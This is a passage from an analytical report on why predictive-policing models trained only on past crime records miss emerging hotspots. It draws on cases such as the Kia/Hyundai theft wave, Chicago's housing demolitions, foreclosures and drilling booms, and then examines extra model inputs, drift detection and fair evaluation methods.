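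Chicago's figures show how much a denominator adds. The city said in a lawsuit that the Kia and Hyundai share of thefts before the wave was in line with their share of cars on the road. If that was about 7 percent, then in November 2022 the risk to a Kia or Hyundai relative to any other car was

(48 / 52) / (7 / 93) = 12.3

The average includes newer cars with immobilizers, so the ratio for the vulnerable ones must have been higher still.

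HLDI published its warning in December 2021, six months before the videos became popular nationally. It compared claims for 2015–19 models without standard immobilizers in the first half of 2019, 2020 and 2021, adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the density of vehicles in the area. Claim frequency did not change significantly in 2020. In 2021, it was about twice the 2019 level across the country, but about 33 times that level in Wisconsin, 16 times in Colorado and 1.35 times in the other states combined. The pandemic and a wave of catalytic converter thefts were also pushing up claims, so HLDI also compared Kias and Hyundais with other makes of the same age. By early 2021, the Kia and Hyundai rate was almost 80 percent higher.

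The warning came early for Chicago, but thefts in Milwaukee had already been rising for more than a year. The bulletin identified the cars at risk, but it did not predict which cities would be next, and its smallest geographical unit was the state. A police department would have needed to combine it with local vehicle registrations to learn anything about particular streets.

Registrations would be an imperfect guide too, because people drive their cars elsewhere. Jobanputra and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own denominator, the number of vehicles owned by local households, which makes theft rates look high in commercial areas with few residents. The strongest hotspot in their data for total thefts is next to Los Angeles International Airport, where the stolen cars were probably mostly rentals and travellers' parked cars. Insurance data cover only cars with comprehensive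 insurance, and theft claims also include stolen parts and belongings. During the wave, some insurers stopped issuing new policies for certain Kias and Hyundais in some areas, which would gradually have removed some of the riskiest cars from the data.

Insurance claims for theft, broken down by car model, can reveal this kind of change quickly, and the Kia wave was not the only case. The claim rate for 2016 Chevrolet Camaros rose from 1.2 times a baseline in 2022 to 3 times in 2023 and 7.4 times in 2024, while the rate for 2015 Camaros hardly changed (HLDI, 2025). A map of all car thefts would not distinguish between the two model years.

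### Did the map of thefts change?

Some evidence from Los Angeles weakens the argument so far. Jobanputra and colleagues studied 521,098 car thefts there from 2000 to 2022. Between 2015–2019 and 2021–2022, Kia's share of stolen vehicles rose from 1.5 to 9.5 percent and Hyundai's from 1.6 to 7.7 percent, but the overall geography of theft changed little. The researchers made kernel density maps of all thefts in different periods and measured how much of the density moved between them. Between 2010–2017 and 2018–2022, 8.5 percent moved, compared with 6.6 percent between the two halves of 2010–2017. A change in how they located the addresses accounts for some of the 8.5 percent.

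A forecasting model that used only past records might therefore have worked well enough in Los Angeles, possibly because vulnerable cars were common where thieves were already active. These cars were often cheap models, and poorer neighbourhoods already had more car theft. With the number of vehicles, population and land area held equal, a 10 percent higher median income was associated with about 10.6 percent fewer thefts. If v is highest on the streets with the most past thefts, most of the new thefts happen there and the ranking may barely change.

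But the density comparison could not have shown a large shift. The shares above imply that the extra Kia and Hyundai thefts made up about 14 percent of all car thefts in 2021 and 2022, so even if all of them had happened where nobody had stolen a car before, only about 14 percent of the density could have moved. The later map also includes 2018 to 2020, which dilutes the effect. The map's 500-metre bandwidth would also make streets A and B look almost the same if they were neighbours.

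Milwaukee would be a better place to look, since at one point 71 percent of its stolen vehicles were Kias and Hyundais. Nobody appears to have published accuracy results for a records-only forecaster during the wave, in Milwaukee or anywhere else, so the failure has to be inferred from what such models leave out. The inference is strong for the first months, when a forecaster could not have known which streets had become riskier. How much accuracy the models lost depends on where the vulnerable cars were, and nobody seems to have measured that.

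Such models could also adapt as thefts accumulated. After a year of the wave, street B would have more recorded thefts than street A about 81 percent of the time, assuming thefts occur independently. A 12-month moving average would then usually rank the two streets correctly, even without data on immobilizers.

### The decline

In February 2023, Kia and Hyundai began offering a free software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without a key when the owner has locked the car with the fob. It came with a window sticker to warn off thieves. According to HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims than similar cars without the upgrade but 50 percent more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in before discovering that they couldn't start the car. A model trained only on completed car thefts would forecast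 less risk on streets where thieves were still trying to steal these cars.

Claim frequency for the cars eligible for the upgrade peaked in mid-2023, at times above 37 per 1,000 insured vehicle years. By December 2024 it had fallen by 71 percent for Hyundai and 68 percent for Kia. The upgrade alone can't explain this fall. Hyundai had upgraded only 41 percent of its eligible cars in the insurance data, so a 46 percent reduction in claims for upgraded cars would lower the overall frequency by only about 19 percent. Claims also fell for cars without the upgrade. HLDI suggests that the publicity and the upgrade deterred thieves from trying these models, though the fad may simply have ended on its own.

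National figures show the same decline. The table's totals come from Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts*, except for 2025. The 2025 total and the shares come from the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB) release *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Experience Historic Decline* (2026). The last column is the total multiplied by the share.

| Year | Vehicles stolen in the US | Kia and Hyundai share | Kias and Hyundais stolen |
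|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.02 million | 21% | about 214,000 |
| 2024 | 850,708 | 16% | about 136,000 |
| 2025 | 659,880 | 14% | about 92,000 |

CollisionWeek's *Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that total thefts fell by another 21 percent in that period, to 268,415, with decreases in all 50 states. But the vulnerable cars are still targets. In Arizona, where thefts fell by 24 percent over the same period, Kia and Hyundai models were still four of the five most stolen vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

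About two million of the nine million cars cannot take the upgrade. Jobanputra and colleagues cite an analysis of Los Angeles data that forecast elevated thefts of the vulnerable models for at least two decades. The steep fall in thefts since 2023 makes that forecast look pessimistic but doesn't refute it. In December 2024, cars eligible for the upgrade still had 10 to 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, compared with an average below 3 for all makes.

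## Demolished housing, foreclosures and boom towns: demographic and economic change

When Chicago emptied its high-rise public housing, homicides on the affected blocks fell by 63 percent in the year the buildings closed. A forecast based on the previous year's records would still have marked those blocks as dangerous.

Economists have also estimated how crime responds to mortgage foreclosures and to oil and gas booms. These studies did not measure forecast accuracy, so this report infers how a model trained only on past records would have performed, based on the size and speed of the change in each case.

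### Chicago's towers

In the 1990s, new federal grants allowed Chicago to start closing and demolishing about 20,000 high-rise flats. The towers stood on only 90 census blocks, in neighbourhoods so poor that nowhere else in the city was comparable. Aliprantis and Hartley (2015), in *Blowing It Up and Knocking It Down*, therefore compared the same blocks before and after closure, using the differences in when the buildings closed.

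The city probably didn't time the closures according to crime trends, which would have made the comparison misleading. Homicides fell in much the same way during the 1990s on blocks that closed early and blocks that closed late, and the emptiest buildings tended to close first. When the researchers shuffled the closure years at random among the blocks, the effect disappeared.

Between 1999 and 2011, the closures accounted for about 15 fewer homicides a year on the tower blocks and about 30 fewer within half a mile of them. Emergency calls about gunshots fell by 86 percent on the tower blocks, and calls about theft fell by 33 percent. The homicide figures are more trustworthy than the call figures because nobody was left in the empty buildings to call the police.

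The study is weakest on where the crime went. Aliprantis and Hartley tracked 765 displaced residents through a 5 percent sample of credit records. Only about 40 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds in the tower blocks, an age group that commits a large share of crime, had a credit record. On the blocks where displaced households arrived, homicide did not change significantly, but calls about gang activity rose by 30 percent and calls about disturbances by 2 percent. Overall, Aliprantis and Hartley estimate that the programme cut Chicago's homicides by 8.5 percent. An Urban Institute and Emory University study found a smaller reduction in violent crime as a whole, about 1 percent in Chicago and 0.7 percent in Atlanta, according to CNU's *In Chicago and Atlanta, public housing tear-downs reduce crime*.

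### Patrols at an empty site

In most of the failures described so far, forecasters miss new crime, but demolition also causes the opposite error, in which patrols keep going to a place after the cause of its crime has gone.

Suppose a cell had a crimes a month before a closure and has b afterwards, and a cell needs an average of c to stay on the patrol list. After t months, a moving average with a window of W months has fallen to a − (a − b)t/W. The cell therefore drops off the list when

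t > W(a − c) / (a − b)

If a forecast averages crime over a 12-month window and uses a cut-off of 2 crimes a month, patrols can continue at a site long after crime there stops completely. They continue for 4 months if the site used to have 3 crimes a month, and for 10 months if it used to have 12. The more crime a site used to have, the longer officers keep making unneeded visits. A three-year window would triple both delays, and PredPol's formula could give the site a positive score for up to a year after its last recorded crime.

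Crime on the Chicago blocks fell but did not stop. A cell that went from 12 crimes a month to 4.4, a fall of 63 percent, would still belong on the hotspot list. The published averages don't show how many of the 90 blocks a police department should have dropped.

The effect also reached well beyond the towers. A circle with a half-mile radius holds almost 90 patrol cells. If crime fell in all of them, a model would rank them too high relative to the rest of the city until the old records dropped out of its data.

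The places where residents moved would have been much harder to spot. Even the small sample of displaced people moved to more than 500 blocks, and those who left public housing areas went an average of 4.3 miles. For most types of crime, the increase on any one block was small or undetectable. A model using only past crime records would have missed these increases for years, with little effect on its forecasts.

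Asking the housing authority which towers were about to close might not have helped police, because they closed as much as several years after their planned dates, and sometimes before them. A forecaster would have needed to know when each building actually emptied.

### Foreclosures on New York streets

About 5.5 million American households lost their homes to foreclosure between 2007 and mid-2013. In *Do foreclosures cause crime?*, Ellen, Lacoe and Sharygin (2013) examined whether foreclosed homes attracted crime in New York City. They compared streets where a home entered foreclosure with other streets in the same police precinct or census tract over the same months.

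*The Impact of Foreclosures on Neighborhood Crime*, a report to the US Justice Department (Ellen and Lacoe, 2015), found that foreclosures had a small effect on crime. Each home in foreclosure raised crime on its street by 0.7 percent and violent crime by 1.4 percent. For homes that went to auction, the figures were 1.4 and 2.6 percent. Most of the effect came from streets with at least three foreclosures. The study followed some 96,000 streets for five years, and only about 1 in 2,700 had that many in any given quarter.

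An average New York street had 3.9 recorded crimes a year between 2008 and 2018. At that rate, a 0.7 percent increase adds one crime every 37 years, which is too small a change for any model to detect from one street's records or to require changing a patrol list.

A street in decline might have both more crime and more foreclosures without either causing the other. To check, the researchers added each street's foreclosures over the following 18 months to the analysis. These later foreclosures could not yet have affected crime, so if they had predicted it, decline would have been the likelier explanation. They mostly did not predict it. It is harder to rule out that some of the added crime moved from nearby streets, or that part of the effect is hidden because empty homes leave fewer neighbours to report crimes.

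CityLab's *Do Foreclosures Increase Crime After All?* (2012) reports that another study, of 142 metropolitan areas, found no direct link between foreclosures and crime. Displacement may help explain this result, because crime that moves two streets away doesn't change a metropolitan area's total.

Much of the raw association between foreclosures and crime in New York arose because both were common on the same streets to begin with. A model with no mortgage data would already have ranked many of those streets fairly high.

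Lacoe and Ellen (2015), in *Mortgage Foreclosures and the Changing Mix of Crime in Micro-neighborhoods*, found that foreclosures in Chicago increased overall crime on a street and moved some property crime from the street into houses. Officers sent to the correct forecast cell could still miss a burglary inside a house.

How long a home in foreclosure raises the risk of crime depends on state law. Across several cities, Ellen and Lacoe found that the added crime came from homes between the first legal notice and the auction, when owners had little reason to maintain them, and not from homes that banks had already taken over. At the end of 2011, foreclosure took an average of 1,068 days in New York and 142 days in Georgia. A 12-month window of crime records therefore has time to fill with new records while a New York home is still neglected, whereas a Georgia home would reach auction before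 the window was half full. The study had no data on foreclosure notices in Georgia, so it could not test whether homes there had the same effect in the shorter time.

### Drilling counties

A drilling boom can bring thousands of workers to a rural county within a few years. In *There Will Be Blood*, James and Smith (2014) compared crime in 215 counties above productive shale, the rock that holds the oil and gas, with crime in other American counties outside the largest metropolitan areas, before and after the boom began in 2005. Geology determines where the shale is, so high crime can't have affected which counties had it.

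Assaults per resident rose by about 12 percent more in the shale counties than elsewhere, and other crimes by about 5 to 10 percent. In Colorado, Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas, assaults were estimated at about 2.4 times the level expected without the boom. (The draft has this as a near doubling, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale.) A separate federally sponsored study found that violent crime rose 23 percent in the oil-producing counties of Montana and North Dakota while it fell elsewhere in the region, according to KRCC's *Bakken oil region boom sent crime rates soaring*.

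The main weakness is the count of residents. The census misses many temporary workers, so crime per resident can rise just because more people are present. In 2012, the oil town of Williston, North Dakota, had 14,716 residents by the census estimate, but between 25,000 and 34,000 people needed local services. James and Smith tried adding all mining employees to the population and got much the same results. But they warn that the mining employment figures are often missing for North Dakota, where the problem is worst, so the check is weakest there.

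A police department deciding where to patrol needs the number of assaults, whatever the population. The study's use of yearly county totals is a more serious limitation for forecasting, because they can't show whether the new assaults happened outside the same bars as before or beside new workers' lodgings.

Whether old records remain a good guide also depends on who committed the added crimes. The published version, James and Smith's *There will be blood* (2017), concludes that changes in age and gender do not easily explain the increase. In *The Impact of Economic Opportunity on Criminal Behavior*, the economist Brittany Street followed people who had lived in North Dakota before the boom. Their offending fell as jobs arrived, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *More frac jobs, less crime*, though the effect shrank somewhat once drilling picked up. If long-standing residents were committing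 fewer crimes while the total rose, newcomers probably accounted for the difference, and local crime records from before the boom would not include their offenses.

At the county level, a model trained only on past records could have kept up reasonably well. By 2011, assaults in the western shale counties were about 2.7 times the expected level. If that ratio rose steadily over six years, it grew by 18 percent a year. A forecast based on a 12-month average lags by about six months, so it would have been about 8 percent too low. Individual towns may have changed faster. Williston's police received 1,000 calls in one month of summer 2011, compared with 4,000 from 2007 to 2009, according to a news report that James and Smith quote. A model trained on those three years would have predicted about 111 calls that month.

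### The same delay can cost more

A steady rise in crime and a sudden jump can take equally long to put a cell on a patrol list, but the number of crimes patrols miss in the meantime can differ greatly. Suppose a department can patrol either a chronic cell with 2 crimes a month or a new one, and chooses between them using a 12-month moving average. The table shows how many more crimes would have happened within the patrol's reach if it had always been in the busier cell.

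| Crime in the new cell | Delay before the forecast ranks it first | Crimes missed, monthly updates | Crimes missed, yearly updates (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 4 a month over five years | 6 months | 1.2 | 11 |
| Jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there | 6 months | 12 | 36 |
| Jumps from 0 to 4 for three months, then stops | Never | 6 | 6 |

With the steady rise, the new cell is only slightly busier than the chronic one when the forecast gets the order wrong, so the forecast misses about one additional crime. Retraining handles this kind of change well if it is done regularly. With a sudden jump, the same delay leads to ten times as many missed crimes, because the new cell has twice as much crime as the chronic one from the first day. Retraining eventually corrects that error, but the three-month flare-up ends before retraining can help.

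A county-wide drilling boom is mostly the first kind of change. A housing tower that closes within a year resembles the second kind in reverse. None of the three studies covers the third kind, which is more typical of a gang dispute or a short lockdown than of demographic change.

### How often streets change

Crime levels change little in most small places. *Spatiotemporal Crime Patterns Across Six U.S. Cities* (Walter, Tillyer and Acolin, 2022) classified 423,462 street segments for every year from 2008 to 2018, or to 2016 in San Antonio. It compared each segment with the whole city and with the other segments within a quarter of a mile. A segment could be part of a high-crime or low-crime cluster, be an exception within one, or not stand out statistically.

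| City | Same category every year | Both a typical street and a high-crime exception in a quiet area, in different years | Streets that were in both a low-crime and a high-crime cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 47.5% | 17.3% | 1 |
| Philadelphia | 53.0% | 11.3% | 76 |
| Chicago | 58.9% | 9.5% | 110 |
| Los Angeles | 60.9% | 6.9% | 192 |
| New York | 66.5% | 10.6% | 103 |
| San Antonio | 69.3% | 3.5% | 74 |

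Only 556 streets, or about 1 in 760, were ever in both a low-crime and a high-crime cluster, in a period that included the foreclosure crisis. Older studies that Walter and colleagues review also found that crime on streets was mostly stable or falling. In Seattle, 84 percent of streets had stable crime from 1989 to 2002, 14 percent had falling crime and about 2 percent had rising crime. In Vancouver, crime was stable on 70 percent of streets over 16 years and fell on the rest. In Albany, researchers sorted the streets into eight groups, none of which had rising crime between 2000 and 2013.

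Neighbourhoods rarely switch from safe to dangerous within a decade, and a department that retrains its model monthly should be able to follow the few that do. This is a serious objection to the idea that demographic change regularly makes crime records useless.

Individual streets are less stable. About 9 percent of streets in the six cities spent at least one year as a typical street in a quiet area and at least one as a high-crime exception there. These streets are the closest match in the data to emerging hotspots, although some were calming down and others probably switched because of a few chance crimes. The high stability figures also include many streets that never stood out statistically, which accounted for 60 percentage points of San Antonio's 69 percent. Such a street could have had a year of unusually high crime without changing category, and a hotspot that lasted a month would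 rarely show up in yearly totals.

The top of the ranking, which matters most for patrols, also changes more than the rest. In St. Louis, about 76 percent of streets never ranked among the worst 5 percent for violent crime between 2000 and 2014. Only 4.1 percent ranked there in more than five of the 15 years, and 0.01 percent ranked there every year.

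## Giving the model more than crime records

A model may miss new hotspots because its inputs leave out the causes of crime, so researchers have tried adding street maps, phone data, weather, land prices and census figures. These additions usually improve average accuracy, sometimes by very little. It is much less clear whether they help predict emerging hotspots, because nearly all the tests score quiet and busy cells together.

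### Scoring a place by what is near it

Risk terrain modeling (RTM) scores a place by nearby features such as bars, bus stops or vacant lots. *Risk Terrain Modeling for Spatial Risk Assessment* (Caplan, Kennedy and colleagues, 2015) presents it as a way to find the places where crime is most likely to emerge, including places that have had none.

An analyst starts with a grid and a list of candidate features. The software notes which features are close to each cell and fits a regression to past crimes, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The expected number of crimes in a cell is then

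E = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where xₖ is 1 if feature k is nearby and 0 if not, and β₀ sets the level for a cell with no such features. Being near feature k multiplies the expected count by exp(βₖ), its relative risk value.

Suppose that value is 3 for a bar and 1.5 for a vacant lot. A cell near both scores 4.5, and a cell near neither scores 1. When a bar opens on a street with no recorded crime, the street's score rises from 1 to 3 as soon as somebody adds the bar to the map. A moving average stays at zero until the first crime.

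RTM still needs crime records, since the weights come from past crimes. It also treats all bars alike, so a quiet wine bar raises the score as much as a bar with a fight every Friday. A crime count would easily separate the two.

### The Budapest comparison

In *Time's Effect on Crime Prediction Precision and Accuracy*, Harmati, Pődör and Tick (2025) compared RTM with kernel density maps in Budapest, using cells 275 metres on a side and 24 candidate features, from cash machines to tram stops. They also tried a combined method that kept only the cells both methods flagged. They drew each theft map from one quarter's data and tested it on the next quarter and on the same quarter a year later. For robbery they used half-years. The table gives the average prediction accuracy index (hit rate divided by the share of the area flagged).

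| Crime and test period | Density map | RTM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, next quarter | 7.17 | 3.46 | 7.39 |
| Theft, same quarter a year later | 7.33 | 3.69 | 7.47 |
| Robbery, next half-year | 5.54 | 4.28 | 2.63 |
| Robbery, same half-year a year later | 5.74 | 4.90 | 2.71 |

For theft, the density map scored about twice as high as RTM. The combined method's small lead over the density map is even smaller when both are averaged over the same quarters. The combined method's average leaves out two quarters in which RTM found no significant features and so produced no map. Over the other six, the density map averaged 7.22 on the next-quarter test. RTM's two failures were probably not due to a shortage of data, since those quarters had 8,147 and 6,200 thefts.

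The index is an imperfect way to rank the methods because each flagged a different amount of land, and smaller areas often score higher. The combined method did poorly for robbery, which is odd because both methods had picked the cells it flagged. The small number of robberies in the city, only 113 to 198 per half-year, may explain this.

Harmati and colleagues conclude that the maps were more accurate on the more distant test period, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the season probably explains the theft result. Density maps drawn from winter thefts scored about 0.74 higher on the following winter than on the spring in between. For maps from the other six quarters, testing a year later lowered the score by only 0.03 on average. Still, year-old maps did about as well as new ones, so theft in Budapest must have stayed largely in the same places, which left little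 opportunity to test RTM's main advantage.

The combined method loses that advantage entirely, because it only selects cells that are hotspots on the density map. A street with a new bar and no recorded thefts could never qualify.

### Where the crime records are nearly blank

A study of burglary in the Swiss canton of Aargau comes closer to testing forecasts for places with little crime history. In *Public decision support for low population density areas*, Kadar, Maculan and Feuerriegel (2019) divided the canton's built-up land into 10,149 cells, each 200 metres on a side. They trained models on two years of data and tested daily forecasts on the third year. The table shows the share of burglary locations captured by flagging 5 percent of the cells, with a separate model for each level of population density.

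| Area | Recent crime only | Place features only | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 4.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Medium density | 8.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| High density | 11.6% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| Whole canton | 16.1% | 23.3% | 24.6% |

In the low-density areas, the crime-only model did no better than random choice, which would capture 5 percent of burglaries. Adding place features such as land use, roads, shops and the make-up of the population more than doubled the hit rate. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful about a place without a crime record there, although the low-density areas had only 151 burglaries in the test year. The model with place features captured roughly 16 of them, and the crime-only model roughly 6.

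But the crime-only model used only recent burglaries, counted in each cell and its neighbours over the past 1, 3, 7 and 14 days. At Aargau's average burglary rate, more than nine in ten cells would have had no burglaries recorded in the previous two weeks on any given day. A 12-month count would have been a much stronger baseline. Some of the improvement from the place features may have come from long-run differences in burglary that older records would also have shown.

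An area with low population density is not the same as an emerging hotspot. Most of the place features stayed fixed throughout the study, so they could help identify a street that was always at risk but not one where the risk had just risen.

### Phone data in four American cities

Phone data can change as quickly as people's routines. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) used such data to forecast crime 12 hours ahead in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. They divided each city into cells of 0.077 square miles, each about nine times the size of a typical patrol cell. For each cell and half-day, they gave the model the crime history, 12 measures of mobility and 26 of the local population. The mobility measures covered phone visits to 11 kinds of place, such as shops, restaurants and hospitals, and the variety of places in the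 cell.

The model was a ConvLSTM, a neural network originally built to predict the next frame of a rainfall radar sequence. Here each frame was a map of part of the city. The team trained the model on the first 90 percent of the data, which ran from 2019 to 2023, and tested it on roughly the last six months.

In every city, the ConvLSTM found more than 65 percent of the cell and half-day combinations that had a crime, but fewer than 10 percent of its warnings were correct. About half were correct if a crime in any adjacent cell also counted, but that makes the target nine times as large. Logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) found fewer than 30 percent of the crimes, while an ordinary LSTM, a network without the map structure, performed nearly as well as the ConvLSTM. The comparison did not include a moving average or a self-exciting model. Albors Zumel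 and colleagues say that a fair test against self-exciting models would first require a more elaborate network.

To measure how much each kind of input helped, the researchers retrained the network without it. The table shows the relative gain in F1, a score that combines the share of crimes found with the share of warnings that are correct.

| City | Adding mobility, 14 days of history | Adding mobility, 2 days | Adding population data, 14 days | Adding population data, 2 days |
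|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 2.1% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Chicago | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Los Angeles | 2.2% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Philadelphia | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

These gains are small. If a network finds 70 percent of crimes and 8 percent of its warnings are correct, its F1 is 0.144, and a gain of 2.3 percent raises it to 0.147. Adding mobility data made the warnings slightly more reliable in all eight comparisons, but the share of crimes found fell in five of them.

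Mobility data helped most when the network used only two days of history. But Advan, the location-data company that supplied it, updates it weekly, so a police department forecasting the next shift would often have no mobility data for those two days.

Albors Zumel and colleagues did not score new hotspots separately, so the small average gain could hide a large benefit there.

### Why adding weather is not enough

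Police in Kanagawa, the Japanese prefecture that includes Yokohama, use a forecasting system with an unusually wide range of inputs. According to criminologist Tadashi Moriyama's 2023 article for Japan's Ministry of Justice, *犯罪予防に焦点を当てたAI活用による刑事司法制度の将来*, they began a trial in 2018 and put the system into regular use in April 2021. It combines five years of crime reports and requests for police advice with temperature, humidity, petrol prices, land prices, elevation, the distance to a convenience store, the number of households aged 65 and over, and the number of car parks within 250 metres. Staff update the weather daily, petrol prices weekly and land prices once a year.

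Many of these inputs can't reveal a new hotspot. Weather on a given evening is much the same across a city, so rain can change the ranking of cells only if the model gives it a larger effect in, say, parks than in shopping centres. Land prices and elevation differ between streets but barely change from month to month. To give early warning of a hotspot, an input has to differ between places and change when the cause of the crime does. A current list of new shops or car parks could meet both conditions.

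Moriyama warns that five-year-old crime data may not reflect present conditions, and that the pandemic may have changed crime patterns a great deal. The officers who run the system worry about its accuracy. New recruits and newly transferred officers find the forecasts useful, while some veterans take little interest in them and trust their own experience.

### Tests in other cities and later years

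A model that has learned real causes of crime should still work somewhere new. In *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks*, Karimova, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that few studies have tried to predict crime across cities, partly because cities classify crimes differently. For example, what one city calls "larceny" another calls "theft", and some categories exist in only one place. They built a network of 3,068 crime types, laws and related objects from Wikipedia, which let them train one model on both Chicago and New York. It beat the existing methods they tried, but its cells were three kilometres on a side, each large enough to hold nearly 400 patrol cells.

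*MoRAX* (2026) reports a more ambitious transfer, between countries. It uses data on people's movements to improve digital descriptions of places. The scores below are for crime in two Chinese cities that were not used to train those descriptions. R² is the share of the variation in crime that a model accounts for.

| City | Satellite-based descriptions alone | Movement data from five other Chinese cities | Movement data from New York and Chicago |
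|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 0.548 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| Guangzhou | 0.672 | 0.727 | 0.742 |

Training on American cities worked as well as training on Chinese ones, so some of the links between movement and crime seem to hold across very different places. But the satellite baseline scored 0.548 without any source city, which suggests that the last step of the test used local crime data. Predictions might be much worse in a city without such data. A high R² can also come entirely from permanent differences between busy and quiet districts.

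Tests on later years are a little more common. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network*, a 2025 paper, describes a model that judges whether two crimes have the same offender. The researchers trained it on cases from 1990 to 2021, then tested it on 1,165 solved cases from 2021 to 2025. At its most sensitive setting, the model found 53 of the 68 true links. At a stricter setting, it found 29, along with 97,013 false links among 678,030 possible pairs. The researchers recommend retraining the model regularly as crime patterns change. However, linking crimes to the same offender is a different task from forecasting where crimes will happen, and the test did not measure how well a model predicts new hotspots.

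The most relevant hint is still the London lockdown thesis, in which data on shops and nightlife helped a model more during the pandemic than before it.

### Late data, changing relations and race

Census data are often years out of date by the time a forecaster uses them. Albors Zumel and colleagues used American census estimates that average five years of survey answers. The estimates for 2022 and 2023 were not yet out, so the researchers reused those for 2021, which cover 2017 to 2021. By the test period in late 2023, the average answer was more than four years old. The Swiss forecasts for 2016 also used old data, with business statistics from 2013. Averaging over several years also understates recent changes. If a neighbourhood's poverty rate jumps from 10 to 20 percent and stays there, a five-year average shows only 12 percent after the first year.

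Even up-to-date inputs can mislead a model, because adding a cause of crime as an input helps only while that cause keeps the same effect. During a lockdown, the bar with a relative risk value of 3 is still on the map, so RTM still triples the score of a nearby street even if it is empty. Conversely, missing immobilizers hardly mattered until thieves learned to exploit their absence. Harmati and colleagues cite research finding that the risk factors for gun crime in Baltimore varied significantly over time.

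The third problem is fairness. The Pittsburgh team excluded demographic data because it can act as a proxy for race even when race is not an input. Suppose a city has a poor half and a rich half with equal populations, and a minority group makes up 80 percent of the poor half and 20 percent of the rich half. If a model that uses only income sends all the extra patrols to the poor half, 80 percent of the minority group will live under extra patrol, compared with 20 percent of everyone else.

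Excluding these data may make forecasts somewhat less accurate. In all four American cities, population data, which included race and ethnicity, improved the forecasts more than mobility data did. The Swiss "place features" included residents' citizenship and the share born abroad, so part of their apparent advantage may come from who lived in an area rather than from its buildings or roads. Leaving out census data doesn't fully solve the problem, since vacant lots and pawnshops may also be concentrated in poor or minority neighbourhoods.

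### Drift detection and retraining

Another remedy is to have the model detect when its predictions have gone wrong. Machine-learning researchers usually call concept shift "concept drift", and *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) describes it as relatively underexplored in forecasting.

A basic drift detector checks each week's forecast against that week's crime reports and compares the hit rate with the usual one. If the gap is too large to attribute to chance, the software raises an alarm and retrains the model on recent data.

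An invented city has 100 crimes a week, and its forecaster normally captures 40. Chance alone gives the weekly hit rate a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049

An alarm set three standard deviations below the normal hit rate goes off when the rate drops under about 25 percent. If a new hotspot adds one crime a week and the forecaster misses it, the hit rate falls from 40 to 39.6 percent, which does not trigger the alarm. Triggering it would take about 58 extra missed crimes a week. A detector for each cell would be more sensitive, but it would still have long delays, as any detector does when counts are sparse.

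Some systems adapt continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. They run several models and give more weight to those that have recently performed well. Suppose a model with a 12-month memory captured 45 percent of last month's crimes and a model with a one-month memory captured 30 percent. Weights proportional to those scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If crime then moves and the scores become 20 and 30 percent, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6. *Utilizing an Ensemble Framework for Real-Time Spatiotemporal Data Streams Concept Drift Handling* reports that a performance-weighted ensemble beat existing methods on two crime datasets.

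Both approaches have to wait for new outcomes. A detector can measure a forecast's error only after the outcome is recorded, and retraining can capture a new relation only once the data include examples of it. At a new hotspot, those examples are the crimes that police hoped to prevent. Late reporting lengthens the wait, for example when burglary victims are on holiday and don't report the crime for two weeks.

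Software can also monitor a model's inputs for changes, which requires no outcome data. This helps little when the model uses only crime records, because its inputs are themselves past crimes. It helps more when the model has a list of liquor licences, since a sudden cluster of new licences shows up before anybody commits a crime there. The cluster shows that the street has changed, but only later crime reports can show whether the old estimate of a bar's risk applies to the new bars.

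### A fair test for emerging hotspots

To test whether extra inputs help predict emerging hotspots, researchers would first need to define an emerging hotspot without looking at any model's forecasts. One possible definition is a cell with at most one recorded crime in the past year and at least four in the following month. Researchers could then have a records-only model and an expanded model flag the same number of cells, and count how many new hotspots each flagged before the second crime. The records-only models should include a 12-month average and a self-exciting model, because a weak baseline would make the new inputs look more useful than they are. False alarms in other quiet cells also matter, because an expanded model could catch every new hotspot near a bar by flagging every cell near a bar.

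Each input must be the version that was available on the day of the forecast. If researchers test a model on crimes from 2022 but give it today's map of shops, the map may include shops that had not yet opened.

One successful year would not be enough. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models perform as conditions change over time, offers a useful format called a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a date at which training stopped, each column is a test period, and each entry is the model's score. Entries for periods after the training cut-off show how quickly the forecasts lose accuracy. A model can score well on held-out data from the training period and still fail on later data. The researchers would fill in one matrix for all map cells and another for emerging hotspots alone.

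They would also need about 140 hotspots per model to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a model that catches 15 percent of hotspots and one that catches 5 percent. Scoring both models on the same hotspots could reduce that number.

A final check would be to rerun the expanded model with its extra inputs frozen at their values from a year earlier. If it correctly predicts as many new hotspots, it has learned which kinds of street tend to be risky but is not responding to recent changes. If it predicts far fewer, the current data are helping it identify new hotspots before they show up in crime records.

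## When reporting and patrols change the record: Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore

Even a fair test of emerging hotspots has a gap, because a new hotspot counts only if its crimes reach the police database. Forecasters learn from that database too, so what they predict is recorded crime:

recorded crime = actual crime × chance that a crime enters the record

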